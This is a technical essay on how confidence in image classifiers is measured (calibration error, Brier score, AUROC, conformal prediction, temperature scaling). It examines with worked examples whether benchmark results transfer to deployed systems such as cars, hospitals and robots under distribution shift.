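# Do confidence measures tested on image classifiers work in complex deployed systems?

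## How confidence is measured on image classifiers

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, such as pneumonia and no pneumonia, or the thousand classes of ImageNet, the field's best-known test collection. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. With each answer, the network also produces a confidence score between 0 and 1, which engineers would like to treat as the probability that the answer is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes two uses for such a probability. A self-driving car could rely more on its other sensors when its pedestrian-detection network has low confidence, and a diagnostic program could pass low-confidence cases to a doctor.

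Many studies now measure how good confidence scores are, mostly on sets of labeled still images. In a car, a hospital, a robot or a software agent built on a language model, the classifier, or the model used in its place, is one component among many, and people care about whether the whole system fails. How much we can learn about such failures from benchmark results depends on which property of the score was measured, and different measures test different properties. For example, a score can be perfect by the most popular measure and still give no help in telling wrong predictions from correct ones.

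### From an image to a score

The last layer of a classifier yields one raw number per class, which practitioners call a logit. A function named softmax turns the $K$ logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into $K$ positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$\pi_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Suppose a network with the classes cat, fox and dog produces the logits 4, 2 and 1 for a photograph. Softmax turns them into 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The predicted class is cat, and the usual confidence score is the largest of these, 0.844.

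A classifier's largest output, the maximum softmax probability, is read as its chance of being right because of how networks are trained. Training reduces log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true class. Expected log loss is lowest only when the outputs equal the true probabilities of the classes given the image, so a network that reached this minimum would have a largest output equal to its chance of being right. Real networks train on finite data and never reach it, so this reading has to be checked. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, a 2016 paper that used the maximum softmax probability to detect errors, also reported how high it is on wrongly classified images and concluded that it is misleading when read on its own.

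### Calibration and expected calibration error

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, a classifier is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. This condition concerns only the top class. A stricter version requires the whole list of probabilities to match the frequencies, including the 0.114 for fox. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) points out that this is very hard to estimate when there are many classes. Most studies therefore check only the top class.

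Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the condition into one number. The evaluator sorts $n$ test images by confidence into $M$ bins, usually of equal width, then compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin $B_m$ and weights the gaps by the share of images in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \big| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \big|$$

For example, a network might classify 100 images with confidence 0.95 and get 90 right, then classify another 100 with confidence 0.65 and get 70 right. It is overconfident by 0.05 on the first 100 and underconfident by 0.05 on the second 100, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.05.

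If we replace the network's scores with a confidence of 0.80 for every image, ECE falls to 0, its best possible value, because the network gets 160 of 200 images right and its accuracy is therefore also 0.80. But because the scores are all the same, they give no help in deciding which of the 200 answers to double-check.

### Brier score and log loss

Two older measures would have detected the trick. The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the network's probabilities and the actual outcome, coded as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Log loss, the training objective described above, is also used as a test measure, called negative log-likelihood. Statisticians call both proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. Both measure the quality of the probabilities as a whole.

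*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of nearly 2,000 calibration experiments, splits the total loss into calibration error and refinement error. Refinement error is the loss that would remain even if someone corrected every score to its true frequency, and it is large when the scores fail to separate easy cases from hard ones. If each score for the 200 images is treated as a forecast that the classifier is right, the original scores have a Brier score of 0.1525, of which 0.0025 is calibration error (0.05 squared) and 0.15 is refinement error. Replacing every score with 0.80 removes the calibration error but raises the refinement error to 0.16, so the total is slightly worse.

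The main difference between log loss and the Brier score is that log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. It is infinite if the network gave probability 0 to the correct class. Berta and colleagues therefore prefer the Brier score as their main measure.

### Telling errors from successes

Failure detection means using confidence scores to catch a classifier's mistakes. The scores should be lower on wrong answers than on right ones, but their exact values don't matter. The standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means the scores do no better than chance.

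In the example, 160 answers are right (90 with confidence 0.95 and 70 with 0.65) and 40 are wrong (10 with 0.95 and 30 with 0.65). A randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one when the right answer has 0.95 and the wrong one has 0.65, which happens with probability 90/160 × 30/40 = 0.42. The two tie with probability 0.47. The AUROC counts each tie as half, so it is 0.42 + 0.47/2, or about 0.66. When every image has confidence 0.80, every pair ties and the AUROC is 0.5.

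AUROC takes no account of how many mistakes there are. A classifier that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time can have the same value. The risk-coverage curve brings accuracy back in. It describes abstention: the system accepts an answer only if its confidence reaches a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise withholds it. Coverage is the share of images whose answers the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those:

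$$\text{selective risk}(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of errors with confidence} \geq \tau}{\text{number of images with confidence} \geq \tau}$$

Moving the threshold from low to high traces out the curve. In the example, a threshold of 0.9 gives 50% coverage at 10% risk, while accepting every prediction gives 100% coverage at 20% risk. With the flattened score, a threshold can only accept every prediction or reject every prediction.

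| Measure | Question it answers | Original scores | All scores 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Do confidence and accuracy agree on average? | 0.05 | 0 |
| Brier score | How far were the probabilities from what happened? | 0.1525 | 0.16 |
| Log loss | The same, with heavy penalties for confident mistakes | 0.481 | 0.500 |
| AUROC | Do right answers score higher than wrong ones? | 0.66 | 0.5 |
| Selective risk at 50% coverage | How many accepted answers are wrong? | 10% | 20% (accepting half at random) |

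Researchers often summarize the risk-coverage curve by the area under it, or AURC. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC puts too much weight on errors at very high confidence, so it does not always improve when the classifier or its ranking of images by confidence does. Their alternative divides the number of undetected errors by the number of all images, including rejected ones. At the threshold of 0.9, that gives 10 out of 200, or a 5% risk that an image is misclassified without being flagged. When they compared 13 kinds of confidence score on six datasets, switching to the new measure substantially changed the ranking of the scores on five of them.

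### Unfamiliar images and sets of labels

If the cat, fox and dog classifier is given a photograph of a teapot, none of its classes is correct, but softmax still produces three probabilities that add up to 1. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging inputs unlike the training data, whether or not the model gets them wrong. Researchers usually test it by mixing ordinary test images with images from another collection and computing how well a score separates the two groups, often again as an AUROC. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a 2021 review, the term comes from the 2016 baseline paper, whose method treats a low maximum softmax probability as a sign that an image is OOD. Failure detection and OOD detection can therefore use the same score and the same statistic, but the score is meant to pick out wrong answers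 in failure detection and OOD images in OOD detection.

Conformal prediction outputs a set of classes instead of a single class, built to contain the true class at a chosen rate, such as 90%. In the common version, the engineer takes $n$ labelled images that the network did not train on and computes, for each image, 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the true class. The engineer then sorts these values from smallest to largest. For a 90% rate, the cutoff $q$ is the value at position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up, which is the 90th value when there are 99 images. For a new image, the set contains every class whose probability is at least $1 - q$.

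A 90% conformal prediction set lists the labels that remain plausible for an image. If the image is drawn at random from the same source as the calibration images, the set contains the true class with probability at least 90%, however poor the network is. A poor network produces large sets, and a set may be too large to act on. The guarantee is an average over images, so the sets may miss a rare and difficult class far more than 10% of the time.

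### Temperature scaling and the findings of 2017

When scores are badly calibrated, the most popular repair is temperature scaling. It works in four steps.

1. Train the network as usual, then freeze it.
2. Run it on a calibration set, a batch of labelled images that it did not train on, and store the logits.
3. Divide all the logits by one positive number $T$, the temperature, apply softmax, and compute log loss on the calibration set. Search for the $T$ that makes the loss smallest.
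4. From then on, divide the logits of every new image by that $T$ before applying softmax.

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. With $T = 2$, the logits 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probability of cat drops from 0.844 to 0.629. Dividing by a positive number never changes the order of the logits, so cat is still the predicted class and accuracy does not change. With only two classes, the order of *images* by confidence also stays the same, so temperature scaling can lower ECE without making the score any more useful for finding mistakes. Temperature scaling has only one parameter, which moves all confidences in the same direction, so it cannot correct both halves of the 200-image example, where 0.95 is too high and 0.65 is too low.

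The search in step 3 is easy because, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, the loss is a convex function of $1/T$ and has a single lowest point as long as the network makes at least one mistake on the calibration set. At that point, the average log loss expected under the rescaled probabilities equals the average log loss measured on the calibration set. If the set is so small that the network makes no mistakes on it, the fit drives the temperature towards zero and makes every prediction certain. The paper traces the idea back to the statistician David Cox, who used the same parameter in 1958 to test whether forecasts of events with two possible outcomes were calibrated.

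Guo and colleagues made ECE widely known. Work from 2005 had found neural networks well calibrated on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network designed in the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for LeNet, and its confidence was well above its accuracy. ECE was between 4% and 10% on most of their datasets. Temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's ECE to 1.26% and beat more flexible methods on most of the image tasks. Matrix scaling, which replaces the single temperature with a full matrix of parameters, overfitted so badly on CIFAR-100 that ECE rose to 25.49%.

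Guo and colleagues' explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the training loss further only by pushing its probabilities closer to 1, and its accuracy on new images does not rise to match. In one training run on CIFAR-100, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test log loss got worse. Greater depth, greater width and weaker regularisation (the penalties that keep a network's parameters small) were all associated with worse calibration, though they did not claim that these caused it.

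It is out of date to say that neural networks are generally overconfident, though this became the standard summary. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a large 2021 study, found no general trend for newer or more accurate image models to be worse calibrated, and some of the newest architectures were among the best calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested more recent models on ImageNet and found them *under*confident. One of these, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 9.4%, which temperature scaling cut to 1.6%. ECE can also differ widely between networks with the same architecture, so a figure applies only to the trained network it was measured on. Guo and colleagues measured 5.48% for a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet, while *Order-Preserving Calibration with Input-Dependent Monotone Logit Maps*, published in November 2026,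 gives 12.80% for a ResNet of the same depth on the same dataset. Different training is the likely reason.

Temperature scaling has become the standard baseline for new methods. In the CalArena comparison across 20 image tasks with more than two classes, a version of matrix scaling with carefully chosen penalties against overfitting performed best. On an average task, it beat close to 95% of the competing methods, while the uncorrected networks beat fewer than 20%. Matrix scaling without those penalties was still hardly better than temperature scaling.

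### Where ECE goes wrong

ECE depends on the choice of bins. Wide bins can hide calibration errors because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel. With 15 equal bins, the two groups in the 200-image example fall into separate bins and ECE is 0.05. With two bins split at 0.5, the same scores all fall into the upper bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so ECE is 0.

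Narrow bins have the opposite fault, because each holds few images. Suppose the network were perfectly calibrated, with true accuracy in the two groups matching its stated 95% and 65%. In samples of 100 images each, measured accuracy would still miss those values by chance, by about 2 percentage points in the first group and 4 in the second, giving an ECE of roughly 0.03. Much of the 0.05 in the example could therefore be noise. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that the usual estimate overstates the binned error and may do so by different amounts for different models, which can distort comparisons between them. In simulations, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found a best number of bins for each sample size, which increases with the size of the test set. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa,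 2024) derives bounds on the bias and a bin count that minimises those bounds.

Papers still differ in how they bin predictions to calculate expected calibration error (ECE). Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, Hekler and colleagues used 15 bins with equal numbers of images, and *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, an October 2026 paper, used 20 bins. ECE figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable. Some newer estimators don't use bins. *V-ECE*, from February 2026, describes one that fits a correction to the scores, then uses it to judge whether each prediction's stated probability is too high or too low. If all of those judgements are right, the estimate is unbiased for the simplest form of calibration error. A wrong judgement adds little error where the true gap between confidence and accuracy is small.

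The flattened score has a true calibration error of zero, so better estimation cannot fix the problem with it. Chidambaram and Ge tested this kind of score on a popular vision transformer, a newer type of image network, using 10,000 ImageNet images for calibration and 40,000 for testing. They replaced every confidence score with the network's accuracy on the calibration images and spread the remaining probability evenly over the other 999 classes. ECE fell from 9.42% to 0.18%, compared with 2.59% for temperature scaling. But log loss worsened from 0.65 to 1.45, whereas temperature scaling improved it to 0.57. Chidambaram and Ge show that several influential papers reported only accuracy and ECE, which would have made the useless score look best here.

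Milder forms of that trick occur in ordinary methods. Histogram binning replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin on the calibration set. In the November 2026 results for the 152-layer ResNet, it lowered ECE from 12.80% to 4.50% but raised log loss from 0.87 to 2.39. Isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function to the scores, had a lower ECE than temperature scaling (3.32% against 3.97%) but about twice the log loss.

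Berta and colleagues conclude that methods for correcting a trained classifier should be compared by how much they improve a proper scoring rule. They argue that a correction that uses only the classifier's output cannot add information about the image, so it cannot reduce refinement error, and any improvement in the Brier score must come from better calibration. If the correction destroys information, the Brier score gets worse. They still report ECE as a diagnostic, which seems right because a very high ECE does indicate that the confidence values are wrong. *JUCAL*, another 2026 paper on calibration, makes this point while listing ECE's faults. A low ECE is much weaker evidence that the values are right.

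### The standard test

To get nearly all these numbers, researchers divide a labelled collection of images at random into sets for training, calibration and testing. Guo and colleagues trained on the 1.3 million ImageNet training images, then used 25,000 others to fit the temperature and another 25,000 to compute ECE. They explicitly assume that all three sets come from the same distribution, meaning the same source with the same mix of content.

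These tests usually make other assumptions without stating them. The images are independent, so a mistake on one has no bearing on the next, and the network's answer never affects which image comes afterwards. The list of classes is fixed and complete. Every image has exactly one correct label, already recorded, so whether an answer is right is never in dispute. Mistakes are also assumed to have no consequences. ECE and the usual forms of AUROC and selective risk give the same weight to confusing two breeds of dog as to mistaking a pedestrian for road, although other measures do account for the consequences of particular decisions.

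Under these conditions the test takes little effort to run and repeat, which is a large part of why researchers could make thousands of comparisons. OOD tests relax one condition by adding foreign images but keep the others. The assumption researchers have most often dropped on purpose is that the data come from a common source. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained or calibrated on and the data it is used on, and calibration on the old data may not hold on the new. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives ordinary examples: a hospital buys a different mammography scanner, a laboratory stains its tissue slides by another protocol, or a wildlife camera is installed in a new place.

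## What it would mean for a confidence measure to transfer

A confidence measure can transfer from a benchmark to a deployed system in three senses, and transfer in one sense does not guarantee transfer in the others. Transfer of value means that the number stays about the same, so an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02 on the benchmark is still about 0.02 in use. A hospital with a new scanner needs this kind of transfer to rely on a published calibration figure. Transfer of ranking means that the method that did best on the benchmark is still the best, which matters if the hospital is choosing between two published methods. Transfer of usefulness means that acting on the score still improves outcomes, for example that sending low-confidence scans to a radiologist prevents misdiagnoses.

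Suppose a network sorts chest X-rays into five diagnoses. Of 1,000 benchmark scans, 200 are hard and 800 are easy. The network gets 60% of the hard scans and 90% of the easy ones right, so it makes 80 errors in each group. Method A gives every hard scan a confidence of 0.62 and every easy one 0.92, for an ECE of 0.02. Method B gives them 0.56 and 0.86, for an ECE of 0.04. With either method, the 200 scans with the lowest confidence are the hard ones. These go to a radiologist, who corrects all 80 errors among them, so the 80 errors on easy scans remain. Now suppose the network is used at three hospitals where it is just as accurate but something else has changed.

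| Setting | ECE of method A | ECE of method B | Misdiagnoses left after referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.02 | 0.04 | 80 |
| New scanner raises all scores by 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 80 |
| New scanner lowers all scores by 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 80 |
| Same scores, but the radiologist reads referred scans too late | 0.02 | 0.04 | 160 |

Where the scores rise, neither value nor ranking transfers, but usefulness does, because the referral rule depends only on the order of the scores. Where the scores fall, ranking and usefulness transfer but value does not. In the hospital with late readings, both published figures are exactly right, but usefulness does not transfer because the score prevents nothing. Value can also transfer without ranking. If a hospital recalibrates method B on its own scans and lowers B's ECE to 0.01, method A's ECE is still 0.02, but A is no longer the better method.

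Whether a confidence measure stays useful also depends on the rule for acting on it. A hospital that used method A and referred every scan with confidence below 0.65 would catch the 200 hard scans on the benchmark. If the scores rose by 0.05, it would refer none, because the hard scans would then have a confidence of 0.67.

### From benchmark to deployment in five premises

People who cite a good benchmark result as a reason to expect a safer system rarely spell out the roughly five premises this argument requires.

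1. The measure holds up on new images. A score that was calibrated on the benchmark, or good at finding errors there, stays so on whatever the system's own cameras record.
2. A score that flags unusual inputs also flags errors, which are what a user mostly wants to know about.
3. "Correct" has a clear counterpart in the system's outputs. A class label is right or wrong. A box drawn around a pedestrian, a planned route or a written summary can be partly right, and a confidence of 0.8 means little until someone has decided what counts.
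4. A component's confidence predicts system failure. Collisions are more likely when the pedestrian detector is unsure than when it is sure.
5. Acting on the score improves outcomes in time. The warning comes while someone or something can still respond, and the response does more good than harm.

Not every use needs all five premises. The hospital that refers a fixed share of scans does not need exact calibration, and a system that never uses an OOD detector does not need the second premise. A system may also be safe even if one of the premises is false, for instance because radar makes up for a poor camera, but then the benchmark result gave no reason to expect the system to be safe.

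### The case for calibrated components

Woodside and Hendrycks (2022) argue that calibrated models could make the systems that use them safer. Their argument appears in the fifth post of their Pragmatic AI Safety series, which lists research that might lower the risk of an AI catastrophe. They compare a model's confidence to the dials in a chemical plant. Operators may ignore uncalibrated dials and miss warning signs, which makes accidents more likely. With calibrated models, operators would know when to override, and engineers could set the level of uncertainty at which a fail-safe or a cautious fallback takes over. Woodside and Hendrycks also argue that machine-learning subsystems are easier to integrate if each one is well calibrated.

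In a car, for example, a planner can combine the outputs of the camera and radar software without knowing how either works, as long as 0.9 means the same thing in both. It can also multiply probabilities by losses, another use given by Woodside and Hendrycks. If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian ahead is above roughly 1 in 1,000. That rule works only if the probabilities are accurate at this extreme, and ECE checks them only coarsely. With 15 equal-width bins, the top bin holds every confidence above 0.933, so "empty road" at 0.999 and "empty road" at 0.95 are averaged together, although the second leaves a 1 in 20 chance that the road isn't empty.

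To be useful to an operator as a dial, a confidence measure must be calibrated and must also vary with how likely each prediction is to be correct. A gauge stuck at the tank's average pressure is right on average, like the classifier that gave all 200 images a confidence of 0.80, but it can't show when the pressure changes. Woodside and Hendrycks nevertheless advise safety researchers against using the Brier score as their main summary of calibration, because it also improves when a model becomes more accurate, and they want safety research that does not speed up AI capabilities in general. That is a fair reason to report calibration separately, but calibration alone does not show whether confidence varies from one prediction to the next.

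A year earlier, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) had put calibration and anomaly detection, a near-synonym for OOD detection, on a research agenda for the field. Both come under monitoring, one of the agenda's four problems. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the people who oversee a model need to know when to trust it and when to override it, and may otherwise defer to it too much. Anomaly detectors would warn operators of hazards and could trigger a fail-safe when someone misuses a system in a new way. The paper adds that detectors must catch most hazards while raising few false alarms, or operators will develop alarm fatigue, and that calibration must also hold on data unlike the training data, which is harder to achieve.

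These are arguments about what would help if it worked. Woodside and Hendrycks themselves list criticisms, including that calibration helps operators without directly reducing the hazards in a model, and that an anomaly detector may notice a dangerous system only when it is too late to stop. They therefore want detectors that give substantial lead time.

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) makes a more recent version of the favourable case. It contrasts 97% accuracy on ImageNet with the one-in-a-billion error rate engineers commonly expect of a safety-critical system. Existing machine-learning methods cannot close that gap on their own, so the system around the model has to. One way is to have the model quantify its uncertainty for each input, so that the system can rely on the model when uncertainty is low and bring in safeguards when it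 is high. For example, the National Academies report suggests that a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer until it can.

This plan requires the confident predictions to be almost perfect, and a benchmark can't show that they are. Even if a network made no errors on 25,000 test images, the number Guo and colleagues used, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate was below about 1 in 8,000. The committee itself warns that general performance metrics are usually not enough to evaluate safety, and that machine-learning researchers have almost entirely studied components in isolation.

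### Competence of the whole robot

In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue for assessing the competence of the whole robot as it acts over time. One of their examples is a delivery drone whose vision network misses kinds of objects it never saw in training. Missing an unfamiliar bird far away is less likely to cause a collision than missing a nearby tree, but an ordinary out-of-distribution benchmark would count each as one miss. They conclude that it is often unclear what results on such benchmarks imply for a robot that uses the model. They consider measuring a model's uncertainty about its inputs an important first step, but think engineers also have to work out how that uncertainty passes through the rest of the decision-making system.

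A drone also cannot abstain as a classifier can, because it has to do something at every moment. If its fallback is to land with limited sensing, it might come down on a busy road. Its behaviour also changes the data its sensors collect. If engineers trained its models of other drones on data from slow, careful flights, those models can become dangerously inaccurate when it flies aggressively.

Correlated errors can make a system unsafe even when its components are perfectly calibrated. A car's vision network learns from shuffled images of many trips in all weathers, but on any one trip it will probably meet only one kind of weather, so its errors can cluster. Suppose a drone's detector reports 0.99 confidence on every frame and is right on 99% of frames, so its ECE is zero, and the drone crashes only if the detector is wrong five times in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance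 that any given five frames in a row are all wrong is 0.01 to the fifth power, or 1 in 10 billion. If all the errors come from fog, which affects 1% of flights and makes every frame wrong, the chance is 1 in 100.

Sinha and colleagues point out that a full robot also has information that a lone classifier lacks, such as readings from other sensors, which can improve estimates of when the vision network is wrong. A runtime monitor that uses this information could perform better than any single component's benchmark score suggests.

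### Leveson's assumptions

Safety engineers were arguing about parts and wholes long before neural networks came into use. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a method of hazard analysis, describe the traditional approach: divide a system into components, study each one alone, then combine the results. It works well for finding the weight of a complicated object. In general it works if taking the parts separately doesn't distort the property of interest, which in turn requires that:

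- each component operates independently;
- each behaves the same when examined alone as it does in the whole;
- there are no feedback loops or other indirect interactions;
- engineers can examine the interactions two at a time and add up the results.

Leveson and Thomas consider this close enough to the truth for older electromechanical systems, but not for the safety of systems that rely heavily on software. In those systems, every part can meet its requirements and the whole can still fail. As the Mars Polar Lander descended, its legs unfolded and produced false signals in its touchdown sensors. The software's requirements did not mention these false signals, so it responded as designed to a touchdown signal and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

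Woodside and Hendrycks cite the same assumptions in criticizing transparency research, which tries to explain what goes on inside a model. They do not apply this criticism to calibration, so applying it to confidence scores extends their argument. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) provides a precedent. It adapted Leveson's method to machine learning because existing analyses tended to examine training data or models in isolation.

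Extending the objection seems fair whenever someone infers a system's safety from its components' scores. A camera and a laser scanner may both fail in the same fog, so their failures are not independent. A classifier that did well on tidy photographs may receive badly cropped ones from the detector. The drone's manoeuvres create a feedback loop. Any two of a late detection, a wet road and a truck close behind may be harmless, but all three together may cause a crash. The objection is much weaker against an engineer who treats confidence as one signal among several and then tests the whole system, because that engineer isn't inferring the system's safety from its parts alone.

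Leveson's *Safety III* (2020) also discusses a real chemical plant, at Bhopal in India, which released toxic gas in 1984 and killed thousands of people. The plant had a high-temperature alarm, many other gauges, and several devices for neutralising or burning off escaping gas. Cost-cutting had undermined many of these safeguards at once, so anyone who multiplied their separate failure probabilities would have wrongly judged the disaster practically impossible. The company had halved its maintenance and operating staff and turned off a refrigeration unit, and two of the devices for dealing with escaped gas were out of service. Bhopal makes it hard to argue that a plant is safe because its dials are good, though it does not refute the dial analogy, since Woodside and Hendrycks claim only that bad dials make accidents more likely.

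### What would count against each premise

A confidence measure fails to transfer if scores calibrated on the benchmark are badly miscalibrated on images from the place of use, or if the benchmark's best methods regularly perform worse than others there. A drop in performance that engineers could predict, or correct with a few hundred local images, would count less against transfer than one that varied unpredictably from site to site.

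The link between unusual inputs and errors can fail in two ways. A detector may flag many inputs that the model handles correctly. In robotics, this can happen because successful runs can also look unlike the training data (*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026). A detector may also miss inputs that the model gets wrong. The National Academies committee notes that networks tend to learn only the features their training task requires, so a new kind of object can differ from the known ones in a way the network does not represent. The clearest evidence against this link would be a score with a high AUROC for foreign images and an AUROC near 0.5 for errors on the same stream of inputs.

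Defining correctness becomes a problem when the calibration result depends on an arbitrary choice. For example, a detector's 0.8-confidence boxes might be right 80% of the time if a box only has to overlap the pedestrian by half, but 55% of the time if it has to overlap by three quarters. Unless the rest of the car requires one of these standards, there is no answer to whether the detector is calibrated.

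Evidence that a confidence measure transfers from component to system has to come from whole drives, operations or tasks. Evidence against transfer would include failures that were just as common when the component was confident as when it was unsure, or a record made up mostly of accidents like the Mars lander's. The failure rates can mislead, though. If the car already slows down whenever confidence is low, low-confidence drives may end in few collisions *because* the score works.

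On the last premise, *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) draws on the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen to list three things people need to rescue a system in trouble: a sign that something is wrong, accurate information early enough to use, and a way to intervene. At the Fukushima nuclear plant, highly trained operators lost both information and means of control when the tsunami flooded the electrical equipment in the basement. A confidence score can supply the sign and some of the information, but it can't supply a way to intervene. A score could therefore predict errors well and still fail to improve outcomes if the warning came too late to brake, radiologists had stopped heeding the alarms, or the fallback caused accidents of its own.

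## Whether calibration survives a change of images

Calibration depends on both the model and the mix of images it is given. The same network's scores can be accurate on one mix and badly wrong on another, so a score that did well on a benchmark may not do well on the images a deployed system's cameras record.

### Day and night

Suppose a car's camera network classifies whether there is a pedestrian ahead, and it assigns a confidence of 0.90 to 600 test images. It is right on 98% of the 500 images that show streets by day and 50% of the 100 that show streets at night. That makes 490 + 50 = 540 right answers out of 600, or 90%, so the score is perfectly calibrated on this test set. But it is 8 percentage points too low by day and 40 points too high at night.

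If a share $n$ of the images with this score come from the night, the true accuracy behind the score is

$$0.98(1-n) + 0.50n = 0.98 - 0.48n,$$

which equals 0.90 only when $n = 1/6$. For a taxi fleet that works evenings, with half its images taken at night, a confidence of 0.90 would mean an accuracy of 74%. On a single trip after dark it would mean 50%.

Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, found the same pattern in ImageNet-C, a collection of ImageNet pictures altered with noise, blur, fog and other corruptions at five strengths. They counted each corruption at each strength as one domain and the clean pictures as another, for a total of 76. A network calibrated on the pooled domains had low calibration error on the pool but much higher error on individual domains. Yu and colleagues compare this to a diagnostic model shared by 20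 hospitals. Each hospital needs confidence scores that are accurate for its own patients, and good calibration on average across all 20 doesn't guarantee that.

### Why one temperature cannot repair it

With two classes, a confidence of 0.90 means that the logits differ by $\ln 9$, about 2.20. Temperature scaling divides that difference by $T$, so the confidence becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2.20/T}}.$$

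The daytime images should have a confidence of 0.98, which requires a temperature of 0.56. The night images should have 0.50, which no finite temperature can produce. Both kinds of image start with the same score, 0.90, so they end up with the same score whatever $T$ the engineer picks. Fitting $T$ to these 600 images gives exactly 1, because 0.90 is already the best single score for the group. The scores therefore don't change, and ECE is zero.

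Other corrections that use only the score have the same problem. A correction can do better only if it also uses other information about the image, such as how dark it is. Yu and colleagues fitted a separate temperature on each domain, then trained a linear regression to predict that temperature from the network's internal features. They used the regression to set the temperature for each new image. On microscope pictures of cells from different experiments, a ResNet-50 had an average ECE per experiment of 9.8% with ordinary temperature scaling and 2.9% with their method. On 14 experiments not used to fit either method, the figures were 13.8% and 5.3%.

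The problem can be partly solved if someone has a set of labelled images from several domains, and if those domains resemble the ones that come later. Roschewitz and colleagues consider that assumption highly impractical. An engineer with no night images can't fit a temperature parameter for them.

### Why a conformal guarantee lapses

Conformal prediction's guarantee holds however poor the network is, but it requires the images to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely.

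With 99 calibration images, the cutoff for 90% coverage is the 90th lowest value of 1 minus the probability given to the true class. If those images and a new one are exchangeable, the new image's value is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being no higher than the cutoff. The 90% coverage rests entirely on this argument, which fails for a night image if the calibration images were mostly taken during the day, because night images tend to have high values and the ranks are no longer equally likely.

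Suppose an engineer wants 85% coverage and calibrates on 99 images from the pedestrian example, of which the network classified 89 correctly and 10 incorrectly. The correctly classified images have a value of 0.10 and the others 0.90, so the 85th lowest value is 0.10. Each new set then contains every class with a probability of at least 0.90, which is only the predicted class. These sets contain the true class for 90% of images in the original mix, which is above the 85% target, but for 50% of images taken at night.

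Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested whether calibration holds across clinics, using tissue slides from five of them. They trained networks to recognise tumours on slides from three of the clinics and set the conformal cutoff with 1,000 images. Coverage met its target on new images from the same three clinics but fell short on images from the other two. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage.

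Coverage also failed when they kept the familiar test images but resampled them so that tumours made up a different share. A hospital could have this problem if it used the same scanner on a population where the disease is more common. In a separate test on skin photographs, overall coverage was as promised, but the sets contained the true class too often for ordinary moles and too rarely for every other condition, including melanoma. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026), which improves a more data-efficient form of the method, gives the same warning about subgroups and shifted data.

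Studies of tabular data rather than images show how far coverage can fall below its target. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested kidney-disease models on a different patient population and found coverage of 22% to 25%, against a target of 90%. Two of the models nearly always gave a set with a single label, which would have looked decisive to a doctor but was wrong for about three patients in four. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a COVID-19 case study of supply-chain tasks, found that good coverage on validation data was a poor guide to coverage on later test data. Coverage ranged from 84% to almost 100% on the validation data and from 12% to 100% on the test data.

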